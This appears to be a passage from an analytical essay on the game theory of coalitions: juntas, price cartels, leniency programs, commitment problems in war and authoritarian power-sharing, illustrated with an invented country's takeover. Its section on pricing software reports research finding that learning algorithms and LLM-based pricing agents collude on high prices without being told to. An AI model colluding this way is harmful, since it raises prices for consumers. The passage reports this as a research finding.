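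In the invented country, the group holds only if its members are patient enough. Suppose each removal takes a year. The investor gets 15 units a year by staying loyal. By helping the company remove the general, the investor would get about 26 for one year and then nothing, because the company would remove the investor next. Loyalty is worth 15/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and this is more than 26 only if δ is above 5/12, or about 0.42. In the other two pairs, the weaker member would refuse to join a removal at even lower values of δ, so this is the condition for the whole group to hold.

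Few people are that impatient by temperament, but a 57 per cent chance that the regime will collapse within the year would lower a δ of 0.95 to about 0.41. Members of a junta who expect it to fall soon may therefore turn on each other first.

The second removal also has to follow quickly. With a δ of 0.9, loyalty is worth 150 to the investor. If the company needed eight years to prepare its move, betraying the general would be worth about 146, so the investor would still refuse. If it needed nine, betrayal would be worth about 157, so the investor would accept.

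In the sequel, a junta member may try to reduce his own power in order to survive. When the members' powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, the other three remove the strongest. If he could cut his power from 10 to 4.5, the weakest self-enforcing majority would consist of him and the members with 3 and 4, and the member with 5 would be removed instead. He would then get 39 per cent of the income. But the others would have to believe that he couldn't rebuild his power later, and the member with 5 would then have the same reason to reduce his own power.

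Holding office can also shift the balance of power. Egorov and Sonin study a ruling party with three factions of powers 3, 4 and 5, in which the leader's faction gains 1 unit of power each period. If the strongest faction leads, it grows to 6 and then to 7, equal to the other two combined. One period later it would have 8 and could remove them. The other two therefore replace the leader while they still can, although doing so carries a small penalty. They choose the next leader from the weakest faction because that delays the next replacement longest.

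The two authors see this kind of rotation in Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and in the Chinese Communist Party after Mao. But they note that China has since removed the limits on its leader's power, so the remaining factions evidently didn't, or couldn't, act in time. The same problem would arise if one member's power grew quickly for some other reason, such as better AI.

### How much depends on the assumptions

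In the model, the side with more power always wins, and everyone knows in advance which side that is. Real fights are less predictable. Suppose instead that a side's chance of winning is proportional to its power, and that the winners divide the income in proportion to their own power. If the investor and the company attack the general, they win with probability 7/12, and the investor then gets 3/7 of the income. The investor's average share is therefore 7/12 × 3/7 = 1/4, which is what the investor already has. The same is true for every member and every possible attack. If fighting brings any loss, a member who cares only about average income would never start a fight, and groups of any size would be stable, including pairs. The pattern of 3, 7 and 15 therefore relies on near-certain victory for the stronger side. That assumption is more plausible for a committee vote than for a battle between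 army units.

A coalition's power may also differ from the sum of its members' power. An army and a company that runs its communications may be much stronger together than that sum, while two generals who claim the same troops may be weaker. We would then need a separate measure of power for every possible coalition, and the shortcuts in this section, such as comparing one member with the other two combined, would no longer work.

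Each member is so careful because removal is permanent. If a deposed general could come back from exile, the investor might help to oust him and later call him back as an ally against the company, so the first removal would be less risky. The model isn't meant for democratic parties because they regularly move in and out of government this way. The possibility of a comeback also gives winners a reason to kill the people they defeat. In another model that Egorov and Sonin describe, a ruler who has executed a predecessor is more likely to be executed in turn, because the next winner fears what that ruler would do if allowed to return.

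The model also assumes that income follows power, so nobody can buy a partner's help with a larger share. This assumption often does little harm. The general could promise the company more than 20 units a year, but the promise would be worthless once the investor had gone. Payment in advance, however, could work. With a δ of 0.9, the company's place in the coalition is worth 200 to it, the general's is worth 250 to him, and sole rule would be worth 600 to him. He could pay the company a little over 200 into a foreign bank account, remove the investor with its help, and rule alone once the company left the country. The general and the company would both gain, but he would need more than three years of the coalition's whole income in hand, which may be the main obstacle to such a deal.

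Finally, the model gives no power to anyone outside the group, so a coalition can shrink without becoming easier to overthrow. Suppose instead that outsiders will overthrow any government whose power is less than 16, and take the members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 again. The three weakest can no longer safely remove the strongest, because they have only 12 between them. But the 3, the 4 and the 10 have 17 together, and they can remove the 5. They can then trust one another, because removing any of the three would let the outsiders overthrow the rest. If the outsiders could overthrow any government with less than 20, all four members would have to stay.

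## How repeated dealing and the threat of punishment hold a group together

The investor in the invented country stays loyal because the company would otherwise remove the investor next. Members of a price cartel can't remove one another in this way, but they sell in the same market month after month, so a member that cheats can expect the others to stop cooperating.

### When loyalty pays

Suppose a member earns C in every period in which everyone cooperates. By cheating, it earns a larger amount, D, for one period. The others then stop cooperating for good, and it earns P, which is less than C, in every later period. Loyalty is worth C/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Loyalty is at least as good if

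δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The threshold is the one-off gain from cheating, divided by that gain plus the loss per later period. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, C is 3, D is 4 and P is 2, so the gain and the loss are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Two robbers who are patient enough can therefore stay silent round after round if each expects a single confession to end the silence for good.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, applies this reasoning to n companies that make the same product at the same cost and divide the joint profit equally. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes all the customers and the whole profit for one period. A price war then pushes the price down to cost, and no company makes a profit from then on. With the joint profit set at 1, C is 1/n, D is 1 and P is 0, so the threshold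 is 1 − 1/n.

| Members | Each member's share | Lowest δ that works | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

A member of a larger group has more to gain by taking everything and less to lose when the arrangement ends.

A period here is the time the others need to notice the cheating and respond. If ten companies need a year, their agreement can hold only if each values next year's profit at 90 per cent or more of this year's. The threshold falls to 66 per cent if they need three months and 28 per cent if they need one. Buyers can make collusion harder by combining their orders. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk, which gave each seller more to gain from undercutting the others and delayed the next chance to retaliate.

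The threat also has to be believable, since a price war hurts the companies that start it. A return to ordinary competition is believable because no company gains by charging more than cost while the others charge cost. Harsher punishments are harder to believe. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival. This loses money in the short term, so it makes sense only if it protects enough profit later.

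### How much the theory permits

The folk theorem is a general result about repeated games. If the players are patient enough, any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game.

This means that three companies with a joint profit of 60 a year could keep to an equal split. With a δ of 0.9, a member will stay loyal for any share of at least a tenth, or 6, so they could also keep to a split of 48, 6 and 6. They could settle on a lower price that earns them 30 in total. They could also compete every year and earn nothing, because no company gains by raising its price alone.

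So the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not whether it will happen or on whose terms. The members still face the bargaining problem that Fearon described, and patience makes it larger because patient members could sustain more ways of dividing the gains.

### What weakens the threat

Members can punish only what they can detect. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel policing itself when demand is uncertain. In a simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, two companies each see only their own sales, and in some periods there are no customers at all. A company that sells nothing can't tell whether the market has collapsed or its partner has undercut it. If it always assumed bad luck, its partner would cheat and blame the market. To prevent this, both companies must start a price war after any period in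 which either sells nothing, then return to the high price some time later.

In this equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still happen. With a δ of 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of a collapse in any period, a two-period war is long enough to deter cheating, and the wars cost the companies about 15 per cent of what they would earn with perfect trust. If the chance is four in ten, the wars must last eight periods and cost about two thirds of those earnings. Above roughly 44 per cent, no war is long enough to deter cheating. A ruling group could have the same trouble if payments to the investor fell and the investor didn't know whether tax revenue was down or the general had kept the difference.

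A very good year can also break a group. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, pointed out that cheating is often most tempting when demand is high, because it brings in more than usual but the later punishment is no harsher. Suppose the three companies have a δ of 0.7, just above their threshold of 0.67. In a normal year they share 60 and stay loyal. If an unusual year brings in more than 70, each would do better to take it all and accept the price war. With a δ of 0.9, the year's total would have to exceed 270.

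Rotemberg and Saloner argued that a cartel would lower its price in good times so that its members would gain less by cheating. The evidence for this is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of American manufacturing, finds little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, although the behaviour of margins in the most profitable industries fits the model.

A known end date is worse than either problem, at least in theory. Nobody can be punished after the last period, so everyone cheats in it. Because everyone expects this, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier period. An uncertain end does much less damage, since it only lowers δ. A market in steady decline falls between the two. If profits shrink by a fifth each period, the minimum δ two companies need to keep cooperating rises from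 0.5 to 0.625.

Members may also be unequal. If a cheater can take the whole profit once and then gets nothing, a member with share s stays loyal only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. A member with a tenth of the profit therefore needs a δ of 0.9, even if it has only one partner. Differences in patience are easier to deal with, because the group can adjust the shares. Suppose two of three members have a δ of 0.9 and the third has a δ of 0.5. An equal split fails because the impatient member needs at least half the profit. The other two need only a tenth each, so the group can give all three what they need and still have 30 per cent left to divide. An impatient member, such as a general who expects to die soon, might therefore end up with the largest share. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* shows that, when shares are flexible, collusion is possible if the members' average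 δ exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members. In this example the average is about 0.77, above the 0.67 that three members need.

### What people do in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Most of them played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, a random draw with known odds decided whether the pair would continue, so the chance of continuing served as δ. For comparison, some pairs played games that lasted only one round. Each person played several games, so they had time to learn.

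These are the percentages of people who cooperated in the first round of a game.

| | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | Cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation is also the safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34 | 51 | 54 |
| Seventh game | 14 | 49 | 56 |
| Fifteenth game | 17 | 53 | 63 |

With experience, people largely stopped cooperating in games where, in theory, cooperation can't last. Where it can last, only about half cooperated on average. Cooperation was always an equilibrium in games with a 75 per cent chance of another round, but by the seventh game the share of people who cooperated in the first round ranged from zero to 76 per cent, depending on the payoffs.

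One reason is that the basic condition ignores how much a loyal player loses if the partner turns out to be disloyal. The last column of the table accounts for this loss by covering games in which cooperating is the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate until betrayed or to defect every time. In the robbers' game, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ reaches 0.5, but this more cautious test requires 0.75, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 2 in the first round. A group may therefore need considerably more patience than the basic threshold suggests. Bruttel similarly found, in experiments with two sellers, that collusion was less likely when the threshold was higher, although in theory it should matter only whether δ is above or below the threshold.

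People also respond to a known end date, though less sharply than the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated more in games with a random end than in games with a fixed end and the same expected length. A later experiment, which Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, did not find that people contributed more to a public good when the end was random, but contributions did fall more steeply as a fixed end approached.

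Other experiments have varied the number of sellers. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had groups of two to five people act as companies choosing how much to produce, where a larger total output lowered the price. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the amount that theory predicts when each company looks after itself, and groups of four or five never colluded.

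Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether groups of four need longer to learn to collude. Over 1,200 periods, pairs gradually became collusive, but no group of four did so permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several other experiments that found more collusion in smaller groups, mostly when the players couldn't communicate. This seriously limits what we can infer from them about a general and an investor who can talk to each other.

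### How long real cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had found guilty since 1990 (*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, 2010). The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. Just under a tenth ended within two years. Almost 80 per cent ended when the authorities intervened, and only six cartels ended mainly because a member cheated. The sample includes only cartels that got caught and probably misses many that collapsed within months, so 8.1 years may be too high for cartels in general.

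Members cheated often, but mostly in minor ways that the others tolerated. They put more effort into preventing cheating. About 80 per cent of the cartels exchanged figures on prices, production or sales, and a similar share divided up customers or territories, which makes poaching easier to spot. Members of a cartonboard cartel sent their figures to Fides, a firm in Zurich that combined them and sent back the totals. Companies in an insulated-pipe cartel had their auditors certify their sales. Every cartel in the sample met in person.

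A third of the cartels also agreed in advance what to do when sales didn't match the quotas. In the vitamin A cartel, a company that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. This removes most of the gain from overselling without anyone having to decide whether it was deliberate, so it addresses Green and Porter's problem and costs the cartel less than a price war. Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to break up on their own.

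Only 19 per cent of the cartels are known to have punished a member, and those were more likely to break up. Punishment could still be useful, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, and the members who did retaliate were often quarrelling about the terms of the agreement. But the finding suggests that a group seen punishing its members is already at risk of breaking up.

The evidence on patience is less consistent. A cartel was more likely to break up if at least one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Such a company needs cash now and may not survive long enough to be punished. General interest rates had no significant effect in this sample. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), a study of over 500 American cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that breakups were more common when real interest rates were high.

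The number of members made no significant difference to how long the international cartels lasted, and Levenstein and Suslow note that every earlier study of this kind had found the same. The average cartel had 7.4 members and the largest had 35. This isn't a fair test of the formula and the laboratory results, which it seems to contradict, because a group of ten that couldn't cooperate would never have become a cartel and entered the data. The larger cartels also often had a trade association to organise them. Small groups may be missing for the opposite reason. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) point out in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that companies that can keep prices high without talking have less need to set up a cartel. I therefore expect size to matter most when a group is forming and its members can't yet speak openly, and less once they have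 built an organisation.

Outsiders can end a cartel too. In the vitamin B6 market, Chinese producers raised their share of world sales from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. The members gave up the cartel because, with little profit left to protect, they had little reason to stay loyal to it.

### Paying the first member to confess

Authorities can also try to turn members against one another. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically granted immunity from fines and prison to the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation begins. The European Commission introduced its own leniency policy in 1996.

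Suppose two companies in a cartel each expect future profits worth 50. The authorities have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the cartel on their own and fining each company 100, so if both stay silent, each can expect 30 on average. A confession ends the cartel. If only one company confesses, it pays nothing and the other pays 100. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

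| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | 30, 30 | −100, 0 |
| **You confess** | 0, −100 | −50, −50 |

Without leniency, a company that confessed alone would pay the full fine of 100, so neither would confess. With leniency, the game becomes a stag hunt. Silence is still an equilibrium, but only while each company thinks its partner is less than 37.5 per cent likely to confess. If expected profits fall from 50 to less than 20, confessing is better whatever the partner does.

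Companies do seem to reason this way. Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, reported its cartel in methionine (an animal feed additive), which no longer had much effect on prices. It did not report its cartel in methylglucamine, which was doing well and whose two members controlled the whole world market. Shell applied for leniency in the wax cartel in March 2005, a month after a meeting at which the members had failed to agree on prices. Leniency may therefore end weak cartels more readily than strong ones.

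Leniency applications in the United States rose from about one a year under an older policy to about two a month under the new one. Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels became more likely to end, from any cause, after 1995. But the authorities were devoting more resources to international cartels at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to leniency alone. They also cite work by Giancarlo Spagnolo showing that partly reducing fines can even make collusion easier.

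Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to infer it from changes in the number of discoveries over time. If leniency makes discovery more likely, discoveries should jump when the policy starts, and if it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. American cases over 20 years followed that pattern, and Miller estimated that leniency had cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent and raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent. These figures depend on his model of how cartels form and end. The later *Price-Fixing Hits Home* includes a null result for the stronger American policy, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

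Leniency also works only if the cartel doesn't control the prosecutor. The company, the general and the investor could each save themselves by going to the police before the takeover, but afterwards there would be no independent prosecutor left in the country to offer them leniency.

### Software that sets prices

Pricing software can track rivals' prices all day and respond to a cut within minutes. By the earlier arithmetic, even a large and impatient group should then be able to collude, because a cheater would gain extra sales only very briefly.

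Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they still learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then all gradually returned to the high price. This is the punishment the theory describes, and the programs learned it by trial and error over a very large number of simulated periods, which a real company might not be willing to pay for.

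Language models don't need that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached high prices in simulated markets, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

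There is also some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices, so this evidence is less direct than that from the simulations.

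All of this concerns prices that rivals can see. Faster software wouldn't help a coalition much if a member secretly paid an officer or secretly worked on an AI system. Responding quickly to reliable information helps, but members of a ruling group might have neither the information nor the ability to respond quickly.

### Who is left to punish

Every calculation in this section assumes that members who are cheated can still retaliate. A company that loses its customers to a cheating partner, for example, still has its factories and can cut its own price. P, the payoff after cheating, is low only because the other members survive to punish the cheater. If the general can arrest the company's directors and take the investor's money in a single night, nobody is left to retaliate, and his payoff in every later year is higher than it was when he was loyal. His patience then no longer protects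 his partners, because the more he cares about the future, the more reason he has to betray them.

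## When one member could remove the others for good

The calculation below is for a group in which a successful betrayal leaves nobody able to retaliate. It is an illustration, not a published model, although Fearon calculates the value of a war between states in much the same way.

Count the group's joint income as 1 a year. A loyal member receives the share s every year, which is worth s/(1 − δ). A member who betrays the others pays a cost c once, for bribes and equipment. With probability p, the betrayer then takes the whole income for good, and otherwise gets nothing ever again. Betrayal is therefore worth p/(1 − δ) − c. If we multiply both values by 1 − δ, loyalty is at least as good when

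s ≥ p − c(1 − δ).

If c is negligible, patience (δ) doesn't matter, and a member stays loyal if their share is at least as large as their chance of taking everything. If c is larger, more patient members are more tempted to betray the others, because they bear c once but would benefit for years.

Suppose the general in the invented country gets a third of the 60 units and would spend 60 units on a coup with a 40 per cent chance of success. With a δ of 0.9, loyalty is worth 200 to him and betrayal is worth 240 − 60 = 180, so he stays. With a δ of 0.95, loyalty is worth 400 and betrayal is worth 420, so he betrays his partners. The table compares him with a member of a price cartel, who can take the whole profit for one year but gets nothing afterwards.

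| δ | Share that keeps the cartel member loyal | Share that keeps the general loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 39% |

### When the shares don't add up

If c is negligible, each member needs a share at least equal to p, their own chance of success. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so a division can satisfy everyone only if the members' chances add up to at most 1.

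With three members at p = 0.3, each needs 18 of the 60 units. That takes 54 and leaves 6 to bargain over. At p = 0.4 each needs 24, or 72 in total, which is more than the 60 available, so however they divide the income, at least one of them would do better by betraying the others.

The members' chances don't have to be equal. Members with chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 can coexist if they get at least 36, 12 and 6 units respectively. An equal split would fail because the strongest member would get only 20 units.

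The three chances can add up to 1.2, even though only one member can end up in charge, because each is the chance of success in a different coup. The general's 40 per cent is his chance in a coup that he starts, on a night he chooses, and the company's 40 per cent is its chance in a coup of its own. A total above 1 means that moving first gives a member an advantage.

### The advantage of striking first

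Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. Expecting to deal with each other for longer doesn't help, because the one who keeps the promise may be killed.

In his formal version, a state is more likely to win if it attacks first than if the other side does. No peaceful division can last if the difference between those two chances is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a fraction of the prize. If each of two partners wins 60 per cent of the time by striking first, and so 40 per cent when the other does, the difference is 20 points. A peaceful division can then last only if the combined costs are at least a fifth of the prize. Even when they are lower, both partners would prefer many divisions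 to a fight, but they can't trust each other to stick to one.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had great faith in attacking first, he found none who thought that someone would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that an advantage to attacking first leaves fewer workable deals and so makes other disputes harder to settle. He also pointed out that some "offensive" weapons raise the chances of both total victory and total defeat, which may discourage a state that cares mainly about survival from attacking.

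So far, each member has counted on the others' loyalty. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that rational rivals might attack only because each feared the other would, though Powell, as Fearon notes, argued that they wouldn't. In the three-member example, whether this fear makes the general strike first depends on what happens after a failed coup. Suppose p is 0.3 and the general is sure that the company will strike this year. If he waits, the company has a 70 per cent chance of failing, after which he and the investor get 30 units each. Waiting then averages 21 units a year, against 18 from striking first, so he waits. But if he expects the investor to take the company's whole share, waiting averages only 14, so he strikes.

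### Costs that patience doesn't shrink

The more patient a member is, the less a one-off loss matters to it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) drew attention to permanent losses, where fighting destroys a fraction d of the income in every later year. Ignoring one-off losses, a member then stays loyal if s ≥ p(1 − d), and δ has no effect. If a coup would cut the joint income from 60 units to 45 for good, a member with p = 0.4 needs only 18 units to stay loyal, so an equal split among three, which gives each member 20, is safe again. A permanent loss of a sixth would be just enough to make that split safe.

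This suggests that the group's source of income matters a good deal. An oil field will probably produce as much for one owner as for three, but a software business may produce less if half its engineers leave after the coup.

The calculation also treats failure as no worse than having no income. A general who fears prison or execution will think it much worse. If he considers it as bad as losing 30 units a year forever, a coup with a 40 per cent chance of success is worth an average of 24 − 18 = 6 units a year to him, and a tenth of the income is enough to keep him loyal.

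### If the second million matters less than the first

Most people get less from each extra unit of income as they get richer, which economists call diminishing returns. A simple way to model this is to let the value of an income rise with its square root, so that someone needs four times the income to be twice as well off. A loyal member then gets √s a year, and a betrayer can expect p × √1, or p. Without a cost of betrayal, the condition for loyalty becomes

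s ≥ p².

At p = 0.4, each member now needs only 16 per cent of the income, or 9.6 units. Three members need 28.8 of the 60 units, so a group that was impossible to satisfy now has more than half its income to spare. An equal split works until p reaches about 0.58. Fearon makes the same point about states, arguing that if both sides dislike risk, both prefer some deals to war even if fighting costs nothing.

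However, much of this effect comes from the fear of ending up with nothing. Suppose a failed betrayer could escape abroad and live on 6 units a year. A member with p = 0.4 would then need about 35 per cent, and three such members couldn't all get that much. Money hidden in a foreign bank could therefore make a member more dangerous to the others.

Diminishing returns also restrain people less if they always have a use for more. An investor who wants to settle other planets may value the fiftieth unit almost as much as the first. If value rises with income to the power of 0.9 instead of 0.5, each member at p = 0.4 needs 36 per cent, so three members again cannot all get enough. If value rises in proportion to income, each needs 40 per cent, as in the original calculation.

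Ambition for rank is harder still to satisfy, because only one person can hold the top post. Suppose the general gives equal weight to that post and to income, and values income by the square root of his share. On a scale where having all the income and the post is 1, an equal third of the income without the post gives him 0.29. A coup with a 40 per cent chance of success gives him an expected 0.4. To stay loyal without the post, he would need 64 per cent of the income. His two partners could give him the post, but if they have the same ambition, each of them would then want 64 per cent, which together is more than all the income.

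If a prize can't be divided, the members could take turns or draw lots for it. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell argues that a lottery is always available in principle. Rivals who would each win a fight half the time could toss a coin, which offers the same odds and destroys nothing. But the loser may still fight, much as a party to a dispute may ignore an arbitrator if no court will enforce the ruling. So Powell regards indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

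### When one member is getting stronger

A division that suits everyone today may not suit them next year. Suppose the general and the company have removed the investor and share the 60 units. The company would win a fight now with probability 0.3, but from next year it would win with probability 0.6, perhaps because its AI systems are improving. A fight would permanently destroy a tenth of the income. The general's δ is 0.9.

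If he attacks now, he has a 70 per cent chance of 54 units a year, which is worth 378. To buy him off, the company can give him at most all 60 units this year. From next year it can insist on at least 32.4 units a year, since it could expect that much from a fight. That leaves him at most 27.6 a year, which is worth about 248 now. Waiting is therefore worth at most 60 + 248, or about 308, so he attacks.

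Both would be better off if he could believe a promise from the company to keep treating him generously after it had grown stronger, but he has no reason to. Fearon stresses that a declining side may fight even when it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. He sees some of this in German thinking before the First World War. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise that it wouldn't.

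Powell's general condition is that peace breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. The shift has to be fast as well as large. If the company's chance rose by only five points a year for six years, it could buy the general off each time. It could also give up part of its new strength. If it handed over enough equipment to keep its chance at 0.45, waiting would be worth up to 381 to the general, slightly more than attacking. Similarly, when one European power gained territory, it sometimes let the others take some too.

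An advantage to striking first meets the same condition. A member who talks instead of attacking gives the other a chance to attack, so power shifts from one move to the next.

Patience again makes an attack harder to prevent. A general with a δ of 0.5 would care little about what he could gain in later years, so he would value attacking now at about 76 and waiting at up to 88. The company could therefore buy him off.

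### Why a longer future can favour a fight

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) models this effect. Two sides can save something today by settling, but they give up the chance of a lasting advantage. A side that does better today is also in a stronger position tomorrow, so the rewards of winning a war compound. In the model, war becomes more likely the more the future matters.

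Armed rivals at peace also have to keep paying for guards. Suppose the general and the company divide the 60 units equally and each spends 6 on protection, which leaves each with 24 a year. If they fight, half of this year's income is lost, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. After the 6 units for protection, each side's expected income this year is 9. From next year, the winner has all 60 and no rival to guard against, so each side's expected income is 30 a year. Fighting is better for both if δ is above about 0.71. For a side that thinks only of this year, peace is better, because it brings 24 instead of 9.

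Powell finds a version of this reasoning in a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He worried that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested the idea in the laboratory. As its theory predicted, open conflict became more likely when the future mattered more. Repeated prisoner's dilemmas usually show the reverse. Conflict leaves the loser weaker and the winner stronger, so the winner has less to fear from retaliation.

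### Why patience can still protect a junta

In the model of juntas by Acemoglu and his co-authors, patient members are less likely to remove one another, because a member who removes others could be removed next.

Whether a member stays loyal depends on how safe the winner would be after removing the others. If victory is permanent, a member with p = 0.4, a δ of 0.9 and no cost of betrayal needs 40 per cent of the income to stay loyal. If a sole ruler instead has a one-in-ten chance each year of being overthrown and losing everything, while a loyal member of the group runs no such risk, ruling alone is worth 316 units rather than 600, and the member will stay for 21 per cent. With a δ of 0.99, less than 4 per cent would be enough, so patience again helps to hold the group together.

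If the loyal member runs the same one-in-ten risk, the two risks cancel out and the required share returns to 40 per cent. If the loyal member runs that risk but a sole ruler would not, the required share rises to 76 per cent. A junta therefore has most to fear from a member who could remove the others and also ensure that nobody ever removed him.

### Allies in the laboratory

Economists have tested what allies do once they have beaten a common enemy. We can work out what to expect from a simple lottery in which two people buy tickets for a prize of 100 and one ticket is drawn at random. If each looks after their own interests, each will spend 25, because beyond that point an extra unit spent raises expected winnings by less than one unit. Each then gains 25 on average, compared with 50 if they had shared the prize peacefully.

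Now suppose the allies must first win the 100 from an outsider in a similar lottery, and the outsider would keep all of it if it won. In theory, the allies have one chance in three of winning if they will share the prize peacefully, but one in five if they will fight over it, because neither wants to spend much to win a prize they will partly waste by fighting.

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) put people in this kind of position. Players formed an alliance against an outside enemy, and after a victory the alliance could break up and its members could fight over the spoils. Any solidarity disappeared once the enemy was beaten, and former allies fought each other even harder than strangers fought for similar prizes. Players expected this and put less effort into the joint fight.

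The last finding is less secure than the others. The working paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), had reported that the prospect of infighting did not discourage allies from spending on the fight against the enemy, and that allies left the fighting to each other much less than theory predicts, even though they had no contact and would not meet again. A general and a company that have planned a takeover together for years would know each other far better than these players did, which might make them more loyal or give them more grievances to settle.

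A second experiment by the same economists, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), varied the shares allies would get if they kept the peace. Unequal shares made fighting among them more likely, and the expected fighting again weakened the alliance against its enemy. We would expect roughly this from the condition s ≥ p when members are equally strong. In the lottery above, anyone offered less than 25 of the 100 would do better by fighting.

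In a summary of the first experiment, the Max Planck Society advised allies to agree on a division before the conflict starts. The second experiment gives some reason to doubt that a non-binding agreement would be enough. Some players could declare in advance that they would not attack their ally, but these declarations were not binding and did not make peace more likely.

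## Rulers and the people who keep them in power

Suppose the general has removed both his partners and controls the whole 60 units a year. He still can't govern a million people alone. He needs officers who will obey him and officials who will collect the taxes, and he has to pay them. Unlike the company and the investor, these backers are not individually his equals, but together they can often bring him down.

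Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers forced out between 1945 and 2002. A coup here means removal by insiders, with or without soldiers. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that, of all changes of leader in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, about two thirds broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. At least half of the changes that broke rules or conventions therefore happened without overt violence.

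### How a ruler escapes his backers

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) is about a ruler who has agreed to share power and then tries to take more than his share. He might give a cousin command of the palace guard. His backers can't be sure whether this is a power grab or an ordinary appointment, and their only real way to stop him is a coup, which may fail.

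Suppose the backers together receive 30 of the 60 units each year. A coup has a 60 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, they get the old terms back under a new ruler, and if it fails, they get nothing. If the appointment is a grab, it reduces their share by 5 units a year and lowers the chance of a successful coup to 50 per cent. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, their place is worth 300 under an honest ruler, and an immediate coup is worth 180. If they wait a year and learn that the appointment was a grab, they get 25 that year and then attempt a coup, which is worth 160 in total. They should therefore wait unless they are already about 86 per cent sure that the ruler is cheating them.

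But the general can do the same thing again. If the evidence is still unclear next year, the backers face a similar choice from a weaker position. After five such steps, they have 5 units left and a coup has a one-in-ten chance of success. A coup is then worth an average of 3 units a year to them, so the general could openly cut their pay to just above 3 units.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the ruler's backers can still credibly threaten the ruler, and "established" once they can't. This distinction helps explain why some dictators fall within months and others last for decades. Svolik gives Saddam Hussein as an example of a ruler who gained personal control and kept it. The early years matter most, because a ruler who survives them has less to fear from insiders later.

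A ruler's backers also face the collective action problem that Olson described. All of them gain if somebody stops the ruler from seizing more power, but whoever tries may be shot, so each would rather leave it to someone else. A large group of powerful backers may therefore restrain a ruler less than it could if its members acted together.

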